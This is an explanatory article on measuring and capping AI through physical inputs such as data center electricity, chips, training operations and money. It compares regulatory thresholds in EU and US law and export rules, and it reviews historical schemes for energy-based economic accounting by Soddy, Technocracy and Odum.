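# Measuring and Capping AI by Electricity, Chips and Other Physical Inputs

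## What physical measures of AI are and why they are proposed

A physical measure of artificial intelligence (AI) is a count of something AI systems materially use or do, such as the electricity a data center draws, the chips inside it, or the arithmetic those chips perform. AI policy researchers propose such counts to track how much AI there is, where it is and who runs it, and, more ambitiously, to limit it by withholding chips, grid connections or computing time beyond some amount. The familiar alternative is to count money, such as investment or revenue. Governments already limit access to physical inputs in at least one way. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

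In late November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the 99 AI data centers it covered could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Its computing equipment alone can draw 1,246 megawatts, compared with average demand of about 800 megawatts in the city of San Diego.

### From the power plant to the model

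Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is power added up over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives an example: eight AI chips training a model for eight hours typically drew about 7.9 kilowatts of power and used 62 kilowatt-hours of energy in total. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, roughly the needs of 800 American households, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site's grid connection limits how much power it can draw. The total electricity used to complete a task, such as training a model, is measured as energy.

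Most electricity for AI travels from a power plant over high-voltage lines to a substation, which lowers the voltage for the data center. Some sites generate power on their own land with gas turbines, as Colossus 1, the older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, did. Inside the building, part of the electricity runs the computing equipment and most of the rest runs the cooling, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Facility overhead is the site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default overhead of 1.2 for the biggest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

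Besides AI chips, the computing equipment includes ordinary processors, memory and the network that connects the machines. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that AI chips use about 40% of a site's power, so they multiply by 2.5 when calculating the whole site's power from the chips' rated power. This multiplier is easily confused with a facility overhead of 1.2 or 1.4, which applies to the power used by everything in the server racks.

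*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs a little over 25 MW before cooling. If cooling and other overhead multiply that by 1.2, the substation has to deliver about 31 MW.

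The chips use that electricity to do arithmetic. One operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* uses a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, for numbers in an 8-bit format whose low precision does little harm in AI work. At that rate, 20,000 chips have a combined speed of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

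No real job reaches the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a job does reach. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, the cluster would deliver about 1.6 × 10^19 useful operations a second.

The last link is the model, which is built through training, a process that adjusts the model's internal numbers over an enormous amount of data. Recent frontier models, the most advanced of their time, take around 10^26 operations to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one calculation a second, that would take 400 million years. The 20,000-chip cluster would need about 73 days. Drawing its full 31 MW throughout, it would use about 54 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 5,000 American households use in a year.

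Inference means running the finished model to produce answers or actions. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 10^14 operations, and that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that number of operations per reply, a trillion replies take as many operations as one frontier training run. A service with a billion users reaches that total after a thousand replies per user, and AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more operations per request than chatbots do. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and half for research and development. Most of the research and development half went to experiments and abandoned models, and only a minor part went to final training runs.

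Chips differ in speed, so counting them requires a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The ratio is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. It still reflects differences in computing capacity that power measurements miss. Amazon's New Carlisle site, where Anthropic's models run, can draw about a quarter more power than Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, but has a fifth less computing capacity.

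### What "AI power" can mean

Apart from electricity, people use "AI power" to mean at least three things: what a system can do, how much work AI does in total, and how much AI someone controls. A physical count helps estimate all three, but some better than others.

When people call a model powerful, they usually mean that it is capable, and testers measure capability by setting tasks. Epoch AI combines many such tests into a single index, which does not count chips or electricity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November 2026, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Capability is still linked to physical inputs. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training operations, data and model size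 grow together. This is why developers keep buying more chips. But Sastry and colleagues note that the curve is a less reliable guide to any particular skill, which can improve suddenly. The number of operations used to train a model therefore gives a rough idea of its capability, at a given date and with the methods of that date, and the electricity used gives a rougher one.

Physical counts are best suited to measuring the total work AI does, because every answer requires operations and every operation uses energy, regardless of the answer's value. They still measure it only roughly, because the amount of useful work per operation changes. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which rated computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

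A country can also have a large total of AI computing power without having strong frontier models. The central estimates for five leading developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with about 20 million worldwide three months later. The dates do not quite match, but Epoch AI separately concludes that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. A country's total could therefore double through other applications without its best model improving.

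It is hard to tell who controls AI computing, because the company that owns the chips is often not the one using them. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and owned very little of it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at that point, much of it for tenants. In Epoch AI's list of record-breaking sites, Colossus 1 has SpaceXAI as its owner and Anthropic as its user. Anthropic chooses what to run there, but SpaceXAI can disconnect the machines. A count of chips or megawatts can help show who has control only if someone also records the owner and the user, and that information comes from contracts rather than meters.

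### The case for counting physical things

The argument for physical measures is that access to AI hardware is easier to control than access to nearly everything else that goes into AI. A trained model, its training data and the code that processed that data are all files, and anyone who obtains a copy can make another at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. But two people cannot use the same computing time on a chip, and whoever holds the chip can keep others from using it.

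"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" lists four advantages of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because an owner can deny access. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and anyone on site can count them. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The paper rates computing power high on all four, data and algorithms low on detectability, and skilled people low on quantifiability. These ratings are the judgment of people making a case, but it is hard to see a plausible reordering that would put algorithms or skilled people first.

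Proponents of physical measures argue that a large AI data center is visible, slow to build and hard to move because it needs land, a grid connection, cooling and scarce chips. Each part of this argument needs qualification.

The largest data centers are visible. They can cover several football fields, their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images, and they leave permit records. Sites below about 100 MW are harder to find, and an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial building. Finding a data center also doesn't reveal whether it is training a frontier model, answering chatbot users or hosting ordinary websites.

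AI data centers are slow to build mainly by comparison with software. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI (now SpaceXAI) brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by using gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power. A regulator who relies on construction for advance warning may have anywhere from four months to a year or more.

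A data center's building, substation and cooling plant are hard to move, but its chips fit on a truck, and computation is even easier to move. Developers could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable and train one model across all of them, so a limit on the size of any single site would not by itself limit the size of a training run.

The scarcity of chips may be the strongest part of the case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a supply that comes almost entirely from one company in Taiwan, TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Electricity has no such bottleneck, since there are power plants everywhere and a company can install its own. This suggests using the two measures for different purposes, because chips are easier to control where they are made and electricity is easier to notice where it is used.

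The argument is also much stronger for training than for use. A single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, so once the file has leaked or its developer has published it, looking for large buildings won't find every copy. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to watch development, when a dangerous model would still be big and conspicuous. Large-scale inference can also be counted, because serving millions of users takes data centers full of chips.

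The paper's 19 authors argue that governments could use such counts to see who is building what, steer computing toward beneficial uses, and enforce rules against reckless projects. They differ widely on which of these policies would be desirable. They warn that such policies could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

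The main objection to physical measures is that two developers can use the same electricity and the same number of operations to train models of very different ability. Sastry and colleagues largely accept this. They call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do, expect any threshold to need revision as chips and algorithms improve, and acknowledge that some specialised systems, including military ones, could pose major risks with very little computing power.

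## Choosing a unit: money, electricity, chips or operations

Governments already use all four units in rules that affect AI. California and New York set heavier duties for developers above a certain revenue, the EU collects data from data centers above a certain electrical power, and the United States restricts exports of chips above a certain speed. The EU and both states also single out models by the number of operations used to train them. Lawmakers chose each unit for a particular purpose, and a unit that suits one purpose can be a poor general measure of AI.

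Five questions can be used to compare the units. How closely does the unit track capability? Who can observe it without relying on the developer's word? How quickly does a fixed limit become outdated as technology improves? How easily can a company lower its count without changing what it does? How many harmless activities would exceed the limit?

| Test | Money | Electricity | Chips | Training operations |
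|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows capability | Loosely, since revenue depends on customers and prices | Loosely, since it depends on the chips and their use | Moderately, as a measure of capacity | Best of the four, though still roughly |
| Who can observe it | Auditors, tax authorities, investors | Utilities and grid operators | Manufacturers, customs officers, inspectors on site | The developer, and partly its cloud provider |
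| Yearly fall in the amount needed for a given capability | About fourfold | About fivefold | About threefold, in H100-equivalents | About threefold |
| Ways to game it | Leases, accounting choices, cheap rental prices | On-site generation, splitting a site | Chips designed to fall just under the line, smuggling | Distillation, shifting work to inference |
| Harmless activities covered | Every large company, if used alone | Every large data center | Scientific computing, most ordinary AI | Few, if the line is high |

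The row on yearly change combines three estimates cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Each year, developers need about a third as many operations to reach the same capability, chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of electricity, and a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations. The electricity needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about 4.8 a year (3 × 1.6), and the money by a factor of about 3.9 (3 × 1.3). These are rough figures from 2024, but their ranking is probably right. Better algorithms and better chips both reduce the electricity needed, so a fixed number of megawatts goes out of date faster than a fixed number of operations.

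### Money

American legislators have tried three monetary tests: the cost of training one model, a developer's total spending on training, and revenue. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It also set a $5 million threshold for models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York amended the act in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a large developer is now one with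 more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. California uses the same test in SB 53, the 2025 law that succeeded the vetoed SB 1047. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Both laws cover a company only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or, in California, has started to. Revenue then determines how much a covered company has to do. The New York law exempts firms of any size that only use, host or build on other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

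The problem with a cost threshold is that prices change. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would need 73 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about 35 million chip-hours. If the developer rents chips at an illustrative $2.50 an hour, the run costs $88 million. At $3.50 an hour, it costs $123 million. SB 1047 would have covered the run only at the higher price, although the resulting model would be the same.

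The annual cost of a data center also depends on how long the owner assumes the equipment will last. In Epoch AI's model, owning a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, even though the chips and building are the same.

Leasing makes it hard to decide whose spending to count. When OpenAI rents a site from Oracle, Oracle records the investment and OpenAI records the rent. Adding the two counts the same machines twice, and very few chips appear among OpenAI's own assets. Newer arrangements are harder to follow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), much of it runs through special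 purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to hold one project's debts, which the largest cloud companies support with leases and guarantees. The Bank put those cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

The Bank was warning about financial stability, but the same arrangements would confuse anyone trying to measure AI by spending. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, the developer pays it to a cloud company for computing time, and the cloud company spends it on the chipmaker's chips. Between them, the companies would record a $10 billion investment, $10 billion of cloud revenue and $10 billion of chip sales, even though there is only one set of chips.

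Revenue can also grow much faster than physical inputs. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year before. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. So over roughly the same period, AI grew by 50% measured by electricity, 200% by users or 400% by revenue. Some of the difference reflects better efficiency, and some probably reflects free users who started to pay, which raises revenue without adding to the amount of AI.

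Money still has advantages as a unit. Companies already keep accounts, auditors check them, and executives can go to prison for falsifying them. No comparable system exists for counting training operations. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), New York will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so outsiders can check for missing names.

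In some ways, the better argument for money is that it measures the company rather than a single model. A developer that learns to build a dangerous model with a tenth of the operations could drop below a training threshold, but its revenue would stay the same. A rule based on the company would also cover the experiments, internal use and security practices that a count of operations for one finished model leaves out. This is a good reason to use money to decide which organisations deserve attention, but a weaker reason to use it as a measure of AI, because companies that don't develop AI, such as supermarket chains, can also have more than $500 million in revenue.

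The revenue test also has a gap, because a start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a frontier model with almost no revenue. New York's original spending test would have made that start-up a large developer, but the amended law subjects it only to the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. A revenue test doesn't work for a military laboratory either, since it sells nothing.

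### Operations

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main legal thresholds for advanced models. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has capabilities great enough to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

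In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An export rule from Biden's last days in office applied the same threshold to exports of trained models' weights, and the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025. The California and New York laws still use the 10^26 threshold.

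The 20,000-chip cluster would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about a week and the American threshold of 10^26 after 73 days. Recent frontier models are well above the first threshold and close to the second.

Operations do best on the first test because scaling laws connect them to a model's performance, and because they are the only one of the four units that belongs to a particular model. They are the hardest to observe, since no meter on the outside of a building counts them, but a developer can estimate them in two ways. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six compute the prediction and four compute the correction. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26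 operations. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the utilisation and the running time. An inspector would probably prefer the second method, because there are records of chips and running times outside the developer's research team.

The count also depends on what the law includes. California adds later fine-tuning to the original training, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting one run into stages. But California has no special clause for distillation. A developer could spend 10^26 operations on a large model, use its answers to train a small one, and release only the small one. The first model would still bring that developer under the law, but another company that trained on the same answers might not be covered. Developers can also get better results from a model by running it longer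 on each answer, which uses operations for inference rather than training.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made a related objection that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. SB 53 did not remove this problem, because it kept the threshold. According to the National Law Review, the California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes. Scher and Thiergart also build much of their scheme around training operations, partly because training tends to need more computing than anything else developers do, which makes it easier to monitor.

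### Chips

American export rules measure chips by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The rules include bit length because most AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and both give a total of about 15,800, so a manufacturer can't make the chip look slower by quoting its 16-bit speed.

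US rules adopted in October 2023 require a licence to sell China a data center chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. They also cover some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine several of them. The first version of the rules, from October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the speed of its restricted chips but had slower connections. After the government closed that gap, Nvidia designed the H20, whose total processing performance of 2,368 is just under a lower threshold of 2,400.

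The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster. Memory speed often limits inference (running a finished model), so the H20 was much better at inference than its official performance figure implied. The government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. When the Commerce Department opened case-by-case licensing for some faster chips in January 2026, it set a limit on memory speed as well as processing performance. Each revision was sensible, but the need for so many in just over three years suggests that even the unit supposed to be easiest to define is hard to define.

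Scher and Thiergart use the export criteria to define an AI chip, but they warn that developers might one day join many consumer gaming chips together for training. A rule broad enough to cover those chips would also apply to the ones in people's homes.

### Chips or the buildings that hold them

Scher and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an international agreement should track AI chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding data centers. They have in mind a wealthy government that is trying to cheat.

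Such a government could divide its chips among many buildings. A training run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, linked over long distances. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already had more than 10 MW in 2023, so an inspector who looks only for unusually large buildings would miss all 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state would pay for the split even if it raised the cost by 30%.

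Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. If a country had to declare every data center above 5 MW, the list would include sites that run classified government networks and have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors who got inside would then look for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power at the time went to uses other than AI.

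That share has since fallen considerably. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, estimates that AI servers used 95 of the 447 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) that data centers consumed in 2025, or 21%. It expects them to use 175 of 565 TWh in 2026, or 31%. These percentages understate AI's share because the totals include cooling and other infrastructure, none of which Gartner assigns to AI. Of the electricity used by servers alone, AI servers account for 33% in 2025 and a forecast 47% in 2026.

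The IEA's figures support the higher numbers. It projects that AI-focused data centers will triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030, according to Spencer Jones (2026) in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or 32% of the IEA's total of 485 TWh. Gartner expects AI servers to overtake conventional ones in 2027, but the IEA projects that AI-focused sites will still account for just under half the total in 2030.

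On either forecast, a rule that covers all large data centers would still include a great deal of ordinary computing, but ordinary computing is no longer "the vast majority" of what it would cover. Gartner expects electricity use by servers to rise by 82 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 80 TWh of the increase. A rule limited to very large new data centers would therefore probably cover mostly AI, although companies also build new sites for conventional servers, if only to replace old ones.

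Scher and Thiergart's remaining argument doesn't depend on that share. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, so monitors could count the chips as they leave. Chips already in use are harder to track, and monitors would have to find them through declarations and inspections. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centers, but think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide and employees can report them.

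### Electricity

The EU requires data centers whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use and other data each year. Five hundred kilowatts is enough to run roughly 390 H100s, or the ordinary servers of a bank or a university. The EU set this threshold to improve energy efficiency, which explains why it is so low and doesn't distinguish AI from other computing.

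Electricity is the easiest of the four units for an outsider to observe, because a utility has its own meter and its own reasons to keep it accurate. Current use has to be read from that meter, since the size of the grid connection shows only how much the site could eventually draw. The IEA notes that operators often ask for a larger connection than they need at first and then add servers over time.

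Neither number is a good measure of how much AI work is done. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. A site's consumption could stay the same while it moved from answering a billion short questions to running a few million agents. This is tolerable in a measure of how much computing is going on, but a serious fault in a measure of what the computing achieves.

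### What $100 billion buys

Companies often announce data centers in dollars, but converting dollars into gigawatts depends on the assumed cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. At that price, $100 billion buys 2.6 GW. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an article from Investing.com, reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Across these estimates, $100 billion could buy from 1.7 to 2.9 GW, a difference about as large as the capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment.

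Part of that disagreement may come from what people mean by a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The newer figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of all computing equipment, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.14 times server power. That is about $43 billion per gigawatt of server power (38 × 1.14), so the price hardly changed, although comparing $38 billion with $44 billion directly would give a 14% drop. Per gigawatt of the whole site's power, both versions give about $30 billion.

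Epoch AI also finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. If it stays flat, $38 billion will buy about a gigawatt of chips both this year and two years from now. But if operations per watt keep rising 1.6-fold a year, the later chips will perform 2.6 times as many operations. A limit in dollars and a limit in megawatts would then both allow more operations, and checking one against the other would not reveal the increase.

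Epoch AI applies one average cost per watt to every kind of hardware, so its cost estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site is higher than for Oracle's Abilene site, which has more computing capacity. Amazon may have paid a quite different price for its own chips.

### Using more than one unit

Most of the laws above combine units, and how they combine them matters as much as the thresholds. SB 1047 would have required a training run to pass both 10^26 operations and $100 million. As computing became cheaper, more runs above 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million and fallen outside its scope. In the EU, either the count of operations or a Commission decision on other grounds, such as how many businesses use the model, is enough. This approach is harder to evade, but it gives officials more discretion and developers less certainty.

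Monitors can also use different units in sequence. Scher and Thiergart propose that they first locate AI computing, then rule out facilities that couldn't support a large training run, and then check what the remaining facilities are doing. Electricity could help with the first step, chips with the second and operations with the third, so that the fewest sites face the most intrusive checks. The first threshold is hard to set. A 10 MW threshold would miss all 20 of the hidden 6 MW sites in their example. The EU's 500 kW threshold would include all of them, if their owner declared them, but it would also include the bank and the university.

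## Earlier schemes to account for an economy in energy

Scientists and engineers wanted to keep an economy's accounts in energy long before anyone proposed to measure AI in megawatts. They reasoned that a kilowatt-hour is the same amount everywhere and in every year, while prices may change for reasons unrelated to what factories can produce. The economist Martinez-Alier traces the idea back to nineteenth-century Europeans such as Serhii Podolinsky, a socialist follower of Marx and Engels. In the twentieth century, the idea led to a theory of money, a plan to abolish money, a method of valuing nature and a clause in an American law.

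### Soddy on wealth and debt

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1921, thought economists had confused wealth with debt. His *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* (1926, expanded in 1933) starts from thermodynamics. Nobody can create energy, and once used, it ends up as lukewarm heat that can't do the same work again. People therefore need a continuous supply of fresh energy to grow food, heat houses and run machines. Soddy defined wealth as the physical things that make human life possible, and argued that producing any of them uses up some of that supply.

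Debt is a legal claim on wealth, and it follows the rules of arithmetic rather than physics. Soddy wrote that anyone can see two pigs, but nobody can see minus two pigs. Pigs also age and die, while a debt at compound interest keeps growing. Soddy imagined £20,000 as a ball of gold nine inches across, lent at 5% a year. If the owner always lent out the interest too, the claims would equal a ball of gold the size of the Earth after 1,070 years (the correct figure is closer to 1,100). Soddy called this the fallacy of compound interest, because arithmetic lets a debt grow towards infinity and no physical quantity can.

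Soddy used energy to show that banks could not create wealth by lending, but he did not propose to price goods in energy. He admitted that his definition of wealth gave no precise way to compare the value of different goods, whereas prices did. He wanted only the state to issue money, and his *The Role of Money* (1934) makes a price index the guide to how much it should issue.

*Frederick Soddy’s contribution to Economic Thought*, from ERA, an Australian monetary reform group, points out that several of Soddy's proposals are now normal practice, including floating exchange rates and official price indexes. Neither requires counting energy. His attack on private banks' power to create money had much less effect, and his sympathy for a conspiracy theory about Jewish bankers has damaged his reputation.

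### Technocracy's energy certificates

The Technocracy movement, which became famous in the United States during the Great Depression, wanted to put engineers in charge of North America and replace money altogether. One of its organisers was the geologist M. King Hubbert, later known for forecasting the decline of oil production. *The Rise and Fall of the Hubbert Curve* (McCabe, 2003) says that Hubbert wrote the movement's textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*.

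The *Technocracy Study Course* objects to money because its value changes with scarcity, people can trade or steal it, they can save it, and it keeps circulating after someone spends it. It proposes replacing money with certificates denominated in energy. A product's energy cost is the total energy a factory uses over some period divided by the number of products it makes in that period. Only a change in the production process can alter that cost.

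A central body called the Continental Control would decide how much energy the continent could use over two years. It would first set aside the energy for new factories, roads, schools, hospitals and the care of children. Every adult would then receive an equal share of the rest.

Suppose there are 100 million adults and the two-year energy total equals the heat from burning 2 billion tonnes of coal. If public needs take half, each adult gets the equivalent of 10 tonnes. A tonne of coal contains about 7 million kilogram calories (the calories on food labels), so the allowance is 70 million over 730 days, or about 96,000 a day. The textbook's example is 100,000 a day, which is about 116 kilowatt-hours, or more than 35 times the energy in an adult's daily food.

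If a factory uses 50 million calories a month to make 10,000 chairs, the price of each chair is 5,000 calories. The buyer signs a certificate, and a clerk punches the item and its price into it. If the factory later installs machines that use half as much energy, the price falls to 2,500 calories.

Certificates would expire after two years because planners wanted to match production to consumption. If people could save them, a later rush of spending would upset the plan. The textbook set the limit at two years because the slowest production cycles, such as that of Cuban sugar cane, took a little over one year. According to the textbook, people would not need personal savings, since everyone would have an income for life.

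Each certificate would be valid only for the person named on it, so that nobody could steal it, gamble it away, use it as a bribe or build up a fortune. It would also show the holder's sex, region and job. Clerks would tabulate the used certificates every day, giving the planners a complete record of who consumed what. The proposal compared this system to the control panel of a power plant.

The two-year total was an upper limit. If the planners allowed for 4 billion tons of coal and people bought goods that required only 3 billion, the other billion would stay in the ground.

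The scheme's weak point is how it prices individual goods. If a violin and a chair each take 5,000 calories to make, they cost the same. When more people want violins than the violin makers can supply, the price can't rise, so officials would have to ration violins or let people queue. The textbook largely avoids the problem by predicting such abundance that most people would not spend their full allowance, but abundant energy would not increase the number of skilled violin makers.

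No government issued energy certificates. Soddy's book sold out in Britain because of the excitement over Technocracy, but he wrote in 1933 that he knew the proposal only second-hand and did not understand it. A web edition of the *Technocracy Study Course* gives 1947 as the year of the last printing, though supporters produced a shorter version in the 1970s.

### Odum's emergy

A joule of electricity can do far more useful work than a joule of heat in lukewarm water, so anyone who adds up different kinds of energy has to account for the difference. The American ecologist Howard Odum converted everything into the amount of one kind of energy, usually sunlight, that went into making it, and called the result emergy.

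Suppose it takes 40,000 joules of sunlight to make one joule of coal, and four joules of coal to make one joule of electricity in a power plant. Ignoring the plant's other inputs, the conversion factor is 40,000 for coal and 160,000 for electricity. One joule of electricity then counts as much as four joules of coal.

Odum's followers assess energy sources with the emergy yield ratio. According to Resilience's *Energy, ecology, and economics revisited*, this is the emergy a source delivers divided by the emergy of the goods and services its operator has to buy. A mine that delivers 1,000 units of emergy and requires 100 units in purchased machinery, fuel and labour has a ratio of 10.

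Labour is hard to convert into emergy, so analysts often multiply a service's cost by the country's average emergy per dollar. This shortcut is practical, but it brings back the prices that the method was supposed to replace.

American water planners tried this kind of accounting in the 1970s. They commissioned a comparison with ordinary cost-benefit analysis for the upper St. Johns River in Florida, then hired a consultant, Meyers, to summarise the field. But cost-benefit analysis in dollars remained the standard method for federal water projects. Emergy is now used mainly by ecologists and writers on energy. Resilience's *Net Energy*, for example, uses it to question claims that wind power returns 20 or 30 times the energy invested in it.

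### Net energy analysis in American law

Net energy analysis has a narrower scope. It measures how much energy a source delivers after subtracting the energy spent finding, extracting, processing and transporting it. It became popular after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act, which became law on December 31, 1974, required officials to consider a technology's potential net energy when they evaluated proposals.

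Two and a half years later, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found that the responsible agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, had made little use of the method. *Net Energy Analysis* (Canfield, 1977) reported that only the fossil fuel office used it when deciding what to fund. The solar office didn't trust the available studies, and the fusion office said it could not analyse a power plant that nobody yet knew how to design. The agency's planning office had budgeted $672,000 over about two years for research on the method.

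The auditors compared two studies that reached very different results. The table shows how many units of energy each technology delivered for every unit invested.

| Technology | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shale | 25.6 | Less than 1 |
| Geothermal power | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| Nuclear fission | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Solar electricity | 4.2 | Less than 1 |

Two studies disagreed about whether oil shale was an excellent source of energy or a waste of it. Of the four sources compared, geothermal power ranked a distant second in one study and far ahead of the rest in the other.

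According to agency officials and analysts, the hardest problem was deciding which inputs to count. Defensible choices can give very different ratios of output to input for the same plant. Suppose a plant delivers 100 units of energy and uses 20 units of fuel and equipment, a ratio of 5. Adding 10 units for the workers' travel and housing lowers the ratio to 3.3, and also counting 70 units of fuel that the miners left in the ground lowers it to 1.

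Some analysts also counted the work of nature. If a mining company dug up grassland, the analysts would include the energy needed to replace the air and water purification the grass had provided. Canfield called this approach "eco-energetics", and it closely resembles Odum's. Its results usually differed widely from those of the other methods.

The auditors recommended a formal plan to solve these problems. Less than two months later, the new Department of Energy absorbed the agency, and net energy never became a main test for federal energy research. Researchers still use it, and their results still depend heavily on their assumptions. Tyner (1988) found that nuclear power produced some net energy under optimistic assumptions, but almost none, or a net loss, under others.

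Supporters did have one impressive example, an analysis cited by Canfield in which the net energy yield of American crude oil had fallen to a tenth of its original level over 40 years while the price of oil stayed fairly steady. This is good evidence that physical measures can capture changes that prices don't, even if they can't replace prices.

### The economists' objections

The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked the whole tradition in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), naming Soddy, Ostwald and the Technocrats. He thought they had copied the methods of physics without asking whether the things they measured mattered to people. An object's usefulness depends on the user's goals and knowledge, which are not physical properties of the object.

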